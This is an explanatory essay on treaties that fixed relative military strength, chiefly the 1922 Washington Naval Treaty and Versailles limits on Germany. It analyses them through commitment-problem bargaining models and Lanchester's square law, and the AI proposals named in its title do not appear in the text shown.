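# Treaties that fixed relative military strength: the interwar naval ratios, the disarmament of Germany and proposals for AI

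## What a ratio treaty is, and why changing power threatens it

A ratio treaty sets the military strength of its parties relative to one another, either as a ratio or as unequal ceilings. In the best-known example, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922 that limited their battle fleets. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the official American printing of the text, lists ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan accepted a lower ceiling than the United States and the British Empire even though nobody had defeated it. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in unequal limits because the Americans would have to cut their own fleet in return, according to the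 National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Germany had no such choice. In 1919 the victors of the First World War used the Treaty of Versailles to limit German forces, including a cap of 100,000 men on the army. The preamble to these clauses, in Harvard Law School's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, presents them as a step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". When the German delegation asked other states to give up conscription within two years, the Allies answered that Germany must disarm first, according to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*. The treaty didn't limit the forces of Germany's neighbours, so Germany's relative strength depended on how large a force they chose to keep. By 1936 Japan had left the naval system and Germany was openly rearming.

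### Tons, ships and ratios

Navies measured a warship by its displacement, the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Because that weight changes with the amount of fuel aboard, the negotiators at Washington defined standard displacement as the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers). The oil a ship carried to cross the Pacific therefore did not count toward its standard displacement.

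The ceilings applied to capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships of the period. For ships built after 1922, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons standard displacement or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of auxiliary vessels, the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that fell below those thresholds.

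Dividing the five ceilings by 105,000 tons gives the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. The United States and the British Empire had parity, which means equal permitted strength, and France and Italy had parity with each other. The ratio compares only permitted tons, not the quality of the crews or the distance a fleet would have to steam before it could fight.

### Weapons and the economy that makes them

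The 1922 treaty limited the signatories' warships, but not the steel mills and shipyards that built them or the taxes that paid for them. If one party's economy grew twice as fast as another's, its permitted tonnage stayed the same, but it could build a larger fleet if the treaty ended.

Governments have sometimes bargained over these deeper sources of strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), a theoretical study of when shifts in power lead to war, gives two examples. The first is the partition of Poland in 1772. Russian victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, and a share of Poland restored the balance by giving Austria land that would add to its future strength. The second is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which placed French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority that could monitor and fine. Chadefaux argues that this let Germany grow without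 causing an uncontrolled shift in power, whereas Versailles had held back the German economy itself. He grants that the High Authority could not physically compel anyone and that the founders also wanted a trading zone, so the Community is a mixed case.

A treaty on weapons requires less of its parties than one on coal and steel, but it also covers less of what makes a state powerful. How much this omission matters depends on why a change in relative power would endanger peace, which is less obvious than it seems.

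### The commitment problem

War wastes things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, the first would win a war with probability 0.3, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The first state can expect 0.2 from war and the second 0.6. Any peaceful division that gives the first between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that such a deal nearly always exists, so any account of war between calculating governments has to explain why the two sides fail to reach it.

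He found two convincing obstacles. One is secrecy. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. No court or police force above states can hold them to their word. The problem becomes acute with a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. A rising state would gladly promise to limit its future demands, since the promise might spare it an attack while it is weak, but everybody knows in advance that it can demand more once it is strong.

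In this argument the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack by its rival. Fearon gives the example of 1914, when German leaders were watching the Russian army grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pressed its interests there whatever it had promised, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

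A decade later, Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several seemingly separate routes to war share this mechanism. One is the preventive war just described. Another is the surprise attack, where a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first and so shifts power towards it. A third is a dispute over territory that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights. In each case, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If the states are very patient and war would destroy a fraction f of everything at stake, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than f/(1 − f). For example, if war would destroy a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

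The speed of a shift in power therefore matters as well as its size. If power shifts a little at a time, the rising state can avoid war by making concessions to its rival, even when the same shift in a single step would cause war. A limit on arms building could help keep the peace even if it only delayed the shift.

### A model in two periods

Chadefaux models the problem as a simple game in which two states, A and B, share a territory worth 1 in each of two periods. At the start of each period, A proposes a division, and B accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory for the rest of the game, and fighting reduces B's payoff by c, once. A wins with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second, where p₂ is larger than p₁ because A is the rising state. B values a gain in the second period at d times the same gain in the first, where d is less than 1. Both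 states know all these numbers and are assumed to be risk-neutral, so a half chance of the territory is worth exactly half of it to them.

The solution runs backwards from the end. In the second period B can always fight and expect 1 − p₂ − c. A has no reason to offer more than that, and B has no reason to refuse it, so that is what B gets. In the first period the most A can possibly offer is the entire territory, worth 1. Peace can therefore never give B more than

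1 + d(1 − p₂ − c).

If B fights at once, it wins both periods' territory with probability 1 − p₁ and pays c, which is worth

(1 + d)(1 − p₁) − c.

B fights when the second expression exceeds the first:

(1 + d)(1 − p₁) − c > 1 + d(1 − p₂ − c).

Taking 1 + d from both sides and collecting the terms gives dp₂ > (1 + d)p₁ + (1 − d)c. Division by d then gives the condition under which no peaceful outcome exists:

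p₂ > p₁(1 + d)/d + c(1 − d)/d.

If d = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.3, the first term on the right is 0.633 and the second is 0.011, so peace fails once A's later chance of winning exceeds about 0.64. If that chance will rise to 0.7, B expects 1.23 from war now and at most 1.18 from peace, even if A hands over everything in the first period. If it will rise only to 0.6, B can get up to 1.27 from peace, so a large enough concession will satisfy B.

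War would leave both states worse off than a division that gave A 30% of the territory and B 70% in both periods. B would get 1.33 from the division and 1.23 from war. A, assuming the same war losses and patience, would get 0.57 from the division and 0.47 from war. Both would sign such an agreement, but B should not trust A to keep it. In the second period, A will have a 0.7 chance of winning a war and B would lose 0.1 by fighting, so A will demand 0.8 of the territory.

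Tripling c, the losses from war, to 0.3 raises the threshold only from 0.64 to 0.67. Larger losses discourage B from fighting now, but they also let A demand more from B later, and the two effects nearly cancel. The starting balance of power matters far more. In this model, the danger comes from a state that is weak now but will soon be strong. If A already has an even chance of winning, the threshold is above 1, so no later rise in that chance can make B fight.

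The figure of 0.64 should not be applied to real states, because it depends heavily on the game lasting two periods. Fearon's version has infinitely many periods, and war occurs if dp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)². The same three numbers then give a threshold of about 0.33, barely above A's starting chance. The threshold is lower partly because B's losses now continue forever, while A can still offer B at most the whole territory for one period as compensation. A fixed cost of 0.1 is also tiny compared with an endless stream of territory.

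### Bargaining over the weapons themselves

So far the states have bargained only over the territory and have taken their strength as given. Chadefaux objects that real governments often bargain over strength too, so he lets A propose a division of both the territory and the military capabilities that will decide the odds in the next period. With that change, war never occurs in the model, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

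His proof depends on freezing capabilities. A proposes a share of the territory equal to its present chance of winning and leaves capabilities as they are, so p₂ equals p₁. In the worked example, B receives 0.7 now and can count on 0.6 later, which comes to 1.24, just above the 1.23 it would expect from war. A gives up its rise but receives 0.66, well above the 0.47 it would expect from war. Fearon had made the same observation in passing, that a rising state can have good reason to limit the sources of its new strength because doing so may avoid an attack.

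A ratio treaty is a bargain of this kind. Chadefaux mentions an informal eighteenth-century version, in which the French minister Choiseul held France's navy to two-thirds of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. His main naval example is the Washington Treaty, with the United States as the rising state. It had a larger economy than Britain and had announced a navy "second to none", so Britain could expect to fall behind. By giving up ships, the Americans removed the prospect that worried the British. Chadefaux offers this as an illustration, and it cannot show that an Anglo-American war was otherwise likely, although he quotes contemporaries who thought one conceivable. He also argues that successful bargains over power leave few traces, because the crises they prevent never happen. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test against the historical record.

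Limits on arms can also help when no state is rising or declining, because deterrence costs money year after year. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to paying for armaments indefinitely if victory would let it stop paying, and he quotes President Eisenhower's worry in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". A treaty that lets all parties spend less weakens this motive even if their relative strength stays the same. The signatories of 1922 cited "the burdens of competition in armament" in their preamble.

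The proof that a freeze keeps the peace depends on two assumptions that a real treaty meets only in part. The treaty must cover every capability that decides the odds of winning a war, and the agreed division must take effect and last until the next round. Scrapping a battleship meets the second requirement for some years, because a replacement takes years to build and its crew takes time to train, but a promise not to start building a new one must be kept every year.

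### Where the bargain fails

Chadefaux lists the conditions under which states cannot bargain their way out of a power shift. The most important for a ratio treaty is economic growth, because the steel and tax revenue that raise living standards can also be used to build ships. A state that destroys part of its fleet but keeps growing will still be much stronger in the long run, so it reassures its rivals only temporarily. To reassure them permanently, it would have to give up growth, and Chadefaux doubts that China, for instance, would do that merely to calm its neighbours.

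Even so, growth does not make war inevitable in Chadefaux's analysis. He takes the hardest case, where every gain in welfare brings an equal gain in strength. Fearon had shown in an unpublished 1996 paper that even then war does not follow if both states care equally about the future and the odds of victory change smoothly. Chadefaux finds that war can follow when one state is more patient than the other. The declining state demands large concessions now to make up for the weakness it foresees. A patient rising state agrees because its growth will soon let it recover what it gave up, but an impatient one refuses, and war follows. He suggests that autocrats are more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. He concedes that nobody can observe a government's patience directly, so the prediction remains untested.

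In one version of the bargain, the rising state does hold back its own growth. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising state that deliberately keeps up trade barriers. The barriers shrink the market that the winner of a conflict would capture, and a conflict now would end the chance of removing them later, so the declining state has less reason to start one. Unlike a limit on battleships, this kind of reassurance requires the rising state to give up income. It works only if the barriers do enough damage to future trade and the rising state prefers a poorer peace to a fight over a richer market. Their evidence is an interpretation of trade between the United States and China. They argue that the removal of barriers after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 prepared the way for the later trade war.

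Military power can also change in jumps because weapons are indivisible. A state's first nuclear weapon changes the odds suddenly, and there is no half-weapon to offer as a compromise. Capital ships were a less extreme case, but the Washington Treaty allowed each one to reach 35,000 tons, so Japan's ceiling amounted to nine ships of the largest size and France's to five. One such ship was a fifth of the French allowance. In Powell's analysis, the size of jump that causes war depends on which state makes the offers. If the dissatisfied state makes them, any jump can be enough, provided both sides are patient. If its opponent makes them, the jump must be at least f/(1 − f), the threshold given earlier.

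A treaty cannot transfer some sources of strength, such as training, morale and tactical skill. Chadefaux replies that these multiply the effect of material forces and cannot replace them, so a state with better crews could offset that advantage by accepting fewer ships. The arithmetic is sound, but both sides would have to agree on how much better the crews are.

Having more than two states creates a further difficulty, because a state that shrinks its navy to reassure one rival also has a smaller navy against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-state model, B must make concessions to a declining neighbour, C, which weaken B against another neighbour, A. B prefers to fight C if the concessions would leave B much weaker against A than it would be, on average, after a war with C. More neighbours make the problem worse. The model assumes that there are no alliances and that A and C have no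 dealings with each other. Chadefaux uses it to show that the problem can arise, and doesn't claim that it usually does.

The last obstacle is domestic politics. Arms carry prestige, and a leader who bargains them away may suffer for it. Chadefaux cites a later naval agreement, which led to an attempt to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, in 1930. A successor may also value a fleet for its own sake, and no government can bind the next one. Powell adds a case in which two countries go to war even though each country as a whole would gain from peace, because the faction in power in one of them thinks winning a war would improve its chances of staying in office.

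For the naval powers, these conditions raise questions of fact. Which state was rising after 1922, and did industrial growth make real strength diverge from the permitted tonnage? Did competition move into the types of ship whose total the treaty had not limited? Japan's ceiling had to suffice against neighbours on the Asian mainland as well as rivals at sea. Did its government come to see a better bargain outside the treaty, or did Japanese officers and politicians refuse a number that marked their country as inferior, whatever the balance of power? In the models, both sides accept the bargain because it is better for them than fighting, but Germany had never freely agreed to its limits. Could those limits last, and what would happen to them if the victors neither disarmed nor stayed willing to enforce them?

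## The Washington Treaty of 1922

### The building race

In 1916 the United States started a programme to build ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By late 1921 it had finished one ship and spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, gave these figures at the opening of the Washington conference, in a speech printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (U.S. Senate, 1921).

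Japan was building towards an "8-8 fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. A 1907 defence plan had already argued for this fleet, and for a navy 70% as strong as the American one, according to the Japan Society's review of a history by Sadao Asada. Japan's parliament authorised the ships in 1920. Britain still had the largest navy, but many of its ships were becoming obsolete. To keep up, it had four new ships in hand of the same type as the Hood, a 41,200-ton battlecruiser that was heavier than any American or Japanese ship afloat.

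Nakatani (2021) writes in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* that the worst outcome for Britain was an arms race in which it would finish third. The empire also faced revolts in Ireland and India and fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan, and four years of war had weakened its economy (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*). According to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, warned the British delegate Arthur Balfour by telegram that Britain would have to join a global arms race if the conference failed.

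Japan could afford the race even less. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American article reprinted by Teaching American History, put Japan's naval spending at nearly half of its national revenue, against less than a tenth in the United States. Its author thought the burden might ruin Japan, or push it into an early war to justify the money already spent. That resembles the case Powell later modelled, in which a state prefers fighting to paying for arms indefinitely. His view of Japanese intentions was hostile, but *The Road to the Washington Conference*, a chapter on Japanese naval policy, also finds that the race put enormous strain on the economies of Britain and Japan in particular.

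The United States had more money than the other powers but less political will to spend it, because the public wanted disarmament. Senator William Borah had pressed a reluctant President Harding to call a conference. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding planned to talk "sweetly and patiently" to the other powers first, and if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" The threat was believable because the American ships were already under construction, though nobody could be sure that Congress would pay to finish them.

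### Hughes's offer

On 12 November 1921, Hughes read out a list of ships to destroy. Delegates had expected a welcome and some general principles. He proposed that the three main naval powers abandon their building programmes, scrap many of their older ships and start no new capital ships for at least ten years. He argued that only a complete stop would work, because "one program inevitably leads to another".

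| | New ships given up | Tons | Older ships given up | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

The total came to 1,878,043 tons, and Japan would also cancel eight ships that it had planned but not begun. Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10, as The Spectator (1921) reported a week later. After the ten years, the United States and Britain could each replace their old ships up to 500,000 tons, and Japan up to 300,000. Hughes left France and Italy for later, because the war had disrupted their navies.

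The three powers were giving up different things. New ships made up 73% of the tonnage that the United States offered to scrap, but only 29% of Britain's. The United States, the rising state in the terms of Chadefaux's model, was mostly giving up the larger fleet it would have had in a few years, while Britain was mostly giving up ships it already had.

According to the 1922 article, the sacrifice of the older ships was nearly worthless. Some American naval authorities, it reported, had wanted for years to get rid of most of the old American battleships on the list because they were too slow and weak to fight in a modern fleet and used up crews and money. The article concluded that the plan barely reduced the effective strength of the three fleets and only stopped them from growing. That description is fair, but the plan's purpose was to stop growth. Keeping a fleet the same size for ten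 years calms a rival more than cutting it by a third and then resuming the race.

### Two ways to count a fleet

Hughes wanted a rule for setting the size of each fleet that did not depend on anyone's opinion of what a country needed. He proposed measuring strength by the tonnage of capital ships and limiting each navy to roughly its existing level. This gave a ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

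The Japanese delegation also argued from existing strength but got a different ratio. According to Nakatani, it put Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. This supported Japan's claim to 70% of American strength, and it would also have entitled Britain to a fleet almost 50% larger than the American one.

Much of the gap came from unfinished ships. The American experts counted these in proportion to the work already done. A half-complete ship counted as half a finished ship of the same size, the Australian Press Association reported on 19 November. The tonnages in Hughes's proposal allow a rough comparison of the rules.

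| Capital ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the Mutsu | 728,000 | 460,000 | 63% |
| Finished ships, with the Mutsu | 728,000 | 493,000 | 68% |
| The same, plus half the tonnage of unfinished ships | 1,037,000 | 621,000 | 60% |
| Every ship as if complete | 1,346,000 | 749,000 | 56% |

The Mutsu was a new Japanese battleship of 33,800 tons. Hughes had listed her as launched but not finished, while Japanese newspapers insisted that she was already in commission. Counting her as finished or unfinished changes Japan's share by almost five points, half the gap between the American and Japanese positions.

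In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, published in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes said that the true figure was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6" and that he had offered 10–6 "to be very liberal". The table only partly supports this. To get close to 50%, one must assume that the Japanese ships were much further from completion than the American ones, or leave out some of the old ships. The first assumption is reasonable, since two of the seven Japanese ships had no keel yet and some of the American ones were more than 80% complete. But the claim that 10 : 10 : 6 simply recorded the facts was too strong, because it recorded them under a rule that favored the country with the most half-built ships.

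Both rules had merit. Counting only finished ships was the better guide to an imminent war, because an unfinished ship cannot fight. The British were more worried about the fleets of 1924 or 1925, which could be better estimated by including construction in progress. The ratios for the two dates differed because power was shifting quickly.

Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister and chief delegate, also argued from need. In a statement that the American press carried, he asked for "slightly greater than 60 percent" of general tonnage because of Japan's geographical position, and perhaps near equality in purely defensive ships. Hughes rejected this approach and told the ambassador that any ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would mean a return to competitive building. He had a point, since every navy can show that it needs more ships, and the British Empire had longer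 sea lanes to protect than anyone else. Even so, geography turned out to be the part of the dispute that the Americans could settle.

Britain accepted the American plan in outline although it lost the most on paper. Its lead consisted largely of ageing ships and would have disappeared anyway, whereas the treaty guaranteed Britain parity. Nakatani adds that the final treaty set no overall limit on cruisers, which Britain valued more than the other powers did because it had an empire to patrol. This omission led to a race to build cruisers.

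### Why 70% and not 60%

The Japanese and American navies each regarded the other as the most likely enemy. Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of its opponent's strength to win a war, assuming the fighting took place in the western Pacific, near its own bases. Nakatani notes that the US Navy broadly agreed, which explains why the Americans wanted to hold Japan below that figure. Both sides therefore believed that a difference of ten percentage points would determine whether Japan could win.

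A simple model of battle, the square law of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, shows how ten points could matter so much. Suppose two fleets of equal quality have A and B ships, and each surviving ship puts enemy ships out of action at a constant rate k. Then

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B gives the same right-hand side, −kAB. The squares of the two fleets therefore shrink at the same rate, and the difference A² − B² stays constant. If the larger fleet A fights until B is gone, it has √(A² − B²) ships left. The larger fleet benefits both from having more guns and from spreading the enemy's fire across more targets.

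A fleet of 10 that meets a fleet of 6 wins with √(100 − 36) = 8 ships left. Against a fleet of 7, it wins with √(100 − 49), or about 7.1, left. In a single battle at full strength, the extra ten points would therefore make the Americans lose about one more ship in ten, but they would still win.

The result is different if the smaller fleet can fight two parts of the larger one separately. The United States had coasts on two oceans, so its fleet might be divided when a war began. A Japanese fleet of strength x that beats a first group of 5 has √(x² − 25) left for the second group of 5. It wins again only if x² − 25 exceeds 25, so x must be greater than √50, or about 7.07. A fleet of 7 finishes the first battle with 4.9 and narrowly loses the second, leaving the Americans with one ship. A fleet of 6 finishes the first battle with 3.3, and the second American group then beats it with 3.7 left.

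This calculation illustrates why a navy might care about the difference, but it is not evidence of how Japanese planners arrived at 70%. Lanchester published his law in 1914, seven years after the Japanese plan of 1907. Naval officers could have worked out something similar for themselves, but Nakatani gives the 70% figure without any supporting arithmetic, and the Japan Society's review links it only to the 1907 plan.

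Distance matters more than dividing the fleet. A fleet that steams across the Pacific burns fuel, wears out its machinery and may lose ships to submarines on the way. Its damaged ships also have no dockyard nearby. Suppose the American fleet of 10 loses some share of its fighting strength before the battle. The square law then gives the following numbers of survivors.

| American strength lost on the way | Against a Japanese fleet of 6 | Against a Japanese fleet of 7 |
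|---|---|---|
| None | United States wins with 8.0 | United States wins with 7.1 |
| 20% | United States wins with 5.3 | United States wins with 3.9 |
| 30% | United States wins with 3.6 | Both fleets destroyed |
| 35% | United States wins with 2.5 | Japan wins with 2.6 |
| 40% | Both fleets destroyed | Japan wins with 3.6 |

If the Americans lose less than 30% of their strength on the voyage, they win at either ratio, and if they lose more than 40%, they are defeated at either. The difference between 60 and 70% decides the war only when their losses fall between those two figures. These losses are hypothetical, and real fleets rarely fight until one side has nothing left. Still, the table shows that anything that made the crossing harder could help Japan as much as a better ratio.

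According to the article of April 1922, Hawaii is 2,100 miles from San Francisco, Guam is 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, and Manila is 1,500 miles beyond Guam. Both Guam and the Philippines are less than 1,400 miles from the main Japanese bases. An American battle fleet could reach Guam from Hawaii without refuelling, but not the Philippines. The author argued that with a fortified base at Guam, the fleet could refuel, cut Japan's sea routes to the south and finish the war fairly quickly, but that without one, a fleet of any size would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii.

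He therefore dismissed the quarrel over 60 and 70% as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim of keeping the Americans from building that base. His reasoning about distance is sounder than this account of Japanese motives. He credited Tokyo with a more deliberate plan than the evidence supports, since Japanese naval officers fought hard for the 70% and their anger at losing it lasted for years.

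### How the deal closed

Katō Tomosaburō conceded the ratio and asked for limits on island bases in return. The result was Article XIX, the Pacific fortification freeze, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on listed Pacific islands. They also agreed not to enlarge existing repair facilities or coast defences there, although they could replace worn-out equipment.

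The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States lists the islands affected, which shows what each side was protecting. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians but left out Hawaii, the Panama Canal Zone and islands near the American and Alaskan coasts. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the Pacific islands east of longitude 110°E, except those close to Canada and those belonging to Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain was later able to build a major base there. Japan accepted the freeze for the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoo (Ryukyu) Islands, Formosa and the Pescadores, but not for its home islands, where its main dockyards were.

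The freeze made it harder for any of the three fleets to reach the others. In *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Michael Krepon quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann's judgement that the treaty secured the home territories of both Japan and the United States. With 40% less tonnage, Japan was unlikely to invade the eastern Pacific, and without bases the Americans would struggle to operate in the western Pacific. But this also left Japan with no serious naval rival in East Asian waters. The 1922 article described this as virtually complete American disarmament in the Far East. By its estimate, Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks of the start of a war, and the Americans would then need about three years to win back a base in the region.

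How much the Americans gave up depends on what they would otherwise have built. Congress was cutting naval budgets and would probably not have paid for a great fortress at Guam. If so, Hughes gave up only bases that would never have been built, and in return Japan accepted a naval limit that took effect at once. But the promise also prevented the United States from building the bases later if Congress changed its mind, and Japan could plan on their absence for as long as the treaty lasted.

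The negotiators made a separate bargain over the Mutsu, one of the most powerful battleships in the world. Donations from the Japanese public had partly paid for it, and Japan refused to scrap it, offering an older ship, the Settsu, instead. This raised Japan's tonnage by about 13,000, so the Americans kept two of their unfinished battleships and scrapped the North Dakota and Delaware, a net gain of 25,200 tons. Britain had no finished ship to match these new ones, so it won the right to build two battleships of up to 35,000 tons each, in exchange for scrapping four older ships when the new ones were complete. The negotiators also raised the long-term ceilings by 5%, from 500,000 and 300,000 tons to 525,000 and 315,000, which kept the ratio the same.

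Battleships were awkward to bargain over because each one was so large. One extra ship for Japan led to two additional modern ships each for the United States and Britain, and the complete stop to building that Hughes had proposed became a stop with exceptions. According to Krepon, the final treaty required the United States to give up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The Americans and the Japanese gave up less than in the opening offer, and the British slightly more.

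Britain and Japan also ended their alliance, which dated from 1902. The Americans disliked it because they might have to fight both navies at once, and parity with Britain alone would have given them little security against that. The two countries replaced the alliance with the Four-Power Treaty, in which they, the United States and France promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific. The new treaty did not oblige them to fight for one another.

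Japan's government accepted the loss of its alliance with Britain calmly. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, a December 1921 report from the American ambassador in Tokyo, describes a meeting of the Privy Council, which advised the emperor. The foreign minister, Uchida, had told the council that the alliance was no longer necessary because Germany and Russia had ceased to be powers of the first rank. He added that Britain, the United States and France would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. The government had transferred the question of the naval ratio from the naval experts to the delegation, to be settled as part of a wider agreement on the Pacific. The councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70%, and none of them raised the matter. Warren heard this account second-hand, and Uchida had an interest in sounding agreeable to the Americans,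 but it is consistent with what Japan then did.

Others in Japan took the loss of the alliance much harder. *Japan Resents the Washington Setback* (1922) complained that four powers would now judge Japan's claims, and that Britain could no longer oppose the will of the United States. On this view, Japan had accepted a smaller navy and lost its only major ally in the same winter.

During the conference, an American codebreaking office known as the "black chamber" was secretly reading Japan's diplomatic cables. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the cables confirmed press reports from Tokyo about what it would take to get Japan to agree to 10 : 10 : 6. Fearon counts secrecy about each side's resolve among the main obstacles to agreement, and the codebreakers had removed most of that secrecy on Japan's side. Hughes could therefore refuse a compromise between 60 and 70% with less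 risk that the Japanese would walk out.

It is hard to say how much this changed the result. Hughes had named his ratio in public before any bargaining began, and he had already called it essential in his November telegram. Newspapers were also reporting what Japan would likely want in return for accepting it. The cables probably gave him the confidence to wait for a figure he had already chosen. Without them he might have settled for something like 65%, but no evidence shows that he would have.

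The last obstacle was a disagreement within the Japanese delegation. Katō Tomosaburō's chief naval adviser, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), regarded 70% as the minimum for national safety. Both men based their arguments on America's far larger industry. Katō Tomosaburō concluded that Japan would lose any building race and might wreck its economy trying, so a treaty that limited the Americans to a 10:6 advantage was better than no treaty. Because the Americans could build many more ships once a war had started, Katō Kanji concluded that Japan needed a stronger fleet on the first day.

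Their disagreement was partly about whether war was coming. If a treaty could prevent it, 60% was probably better than the share Japan would have after ten more years of an arms race. If war was inevitable, the size of the fleet at its outbreak mattered most, and Japan had just accepted less than its own planners thought necessary. Katō Tomosaburō overruled the protests of the naval officers in Washington. Few others could have done so, but he was a full admiral as well as the minister. Katō Kanji declared that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the 60%.

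Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in 1922 and died the following year. According to the Japan Society's review, Asada considers him the navy's last effective leader. The officers who continued to support the limits became known as the Treaty Faction, and their opponents, who gathered around Katō Kanji, as the Fleet Faction. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) finds that opposition was strongest in the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, while the Navy Ministry, which had to deal with the cabinet and the budget, defended the treaty.

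### The terms

France and Italy joined because Britain did not want to be the only European power under a limit. Each received a third of the British ceiling. France had wanted twice as much and resented parity with Italy. It had to defend both an Atlantic and a Mediterranean coast, separated by Spain and Portugal, so equal fleets gave Italy an advantage in the Mediterranean, where the two navies were likely to meet.

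| | Capital ships: long-term ceiling (tons) | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Aircraft carriers: ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 500,650, rising to 525,850 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 580,450, falling to 558,950 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 221,170 (metric) | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 182,800 (metric) | 60,000 |

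The ceilings in the first column applied to replacement ships, most of which the navies could not start building before the 1930s. Until then, each navy had the ships in the second column. After the United States and Britain made the changes the treaty permitted, Japan's capital ship tonnage was 57% of the American total and 54% of the British, somewhat less than the 60% set by the treaty ratio. Britain had 6% more tonnage than the United States, but its ships were older on average.

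No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The parties could not start building any for ten years from 12 November 1921, apart from the two British ships and some replacements that France and Italy could begin in 1927, 1929 and 1931. After that, a party could replace a ship once it was 20 years old and could lay the new keel when the old ship was 17. To stop navies from gradually rebuilding old ships into new ones, the treaty allowed reconstruction only to protect against air and submarine attack, and this could add no more than 3,000 tons per ship. France and Italy could also fit better armour and larger guns.

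The treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, in the same 5:5:3 ratio for the three main powers as capital ships. Hughes had first proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan, and the treaty raised these figures by more than two thirds. A carrier could not exceed 27,000 tons, but each party could build two of up to 33,000 tons, and could use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The limits were generous partly because nobody yet knew what carriers could do. The treaty classed all carriers existing in 1921 as experimental and let their owners replace them at any time. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, arguing that commercial planes could easily be adapted for war.

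Hughes had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of auxiliary vessels. His plan gave the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons each of submarines, and Japan 60% of those amounts. The British and French would not accept these limits, so the treaty limited only the size and guns of each auxiliary vessel.

Several clauses closed off ways around the limits. A party could not sell or give a warship to another country's navy, and its shipyards could not build foreign customers any ship that would break the rules for its own fleet. In a war it could not seize ships it was building for others. It could strengthen the decks of merchant ships to take guns of up to 6 inches but could not otherwise prepare to arm them in peacetime. In the American draft, Hughes had also proposed a ban on making hull sections, engines or guns for a replacement ship before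 the government had authorised the ship. This would have prevented a country from stockpiling parts for a sudden start, but the signed text left it out.

The rules on scrapping were more exact than those on building. The treaty came into force in August 1923. Within six months of that date, each of the three main powers had to make its surplus ships useless for war by removing the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments, radio equipment and either the armour or the engines. Within eighteen months, it had to sink each ship, break it up or convert it into a target. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the navies scrapped their ships as the treaty required.

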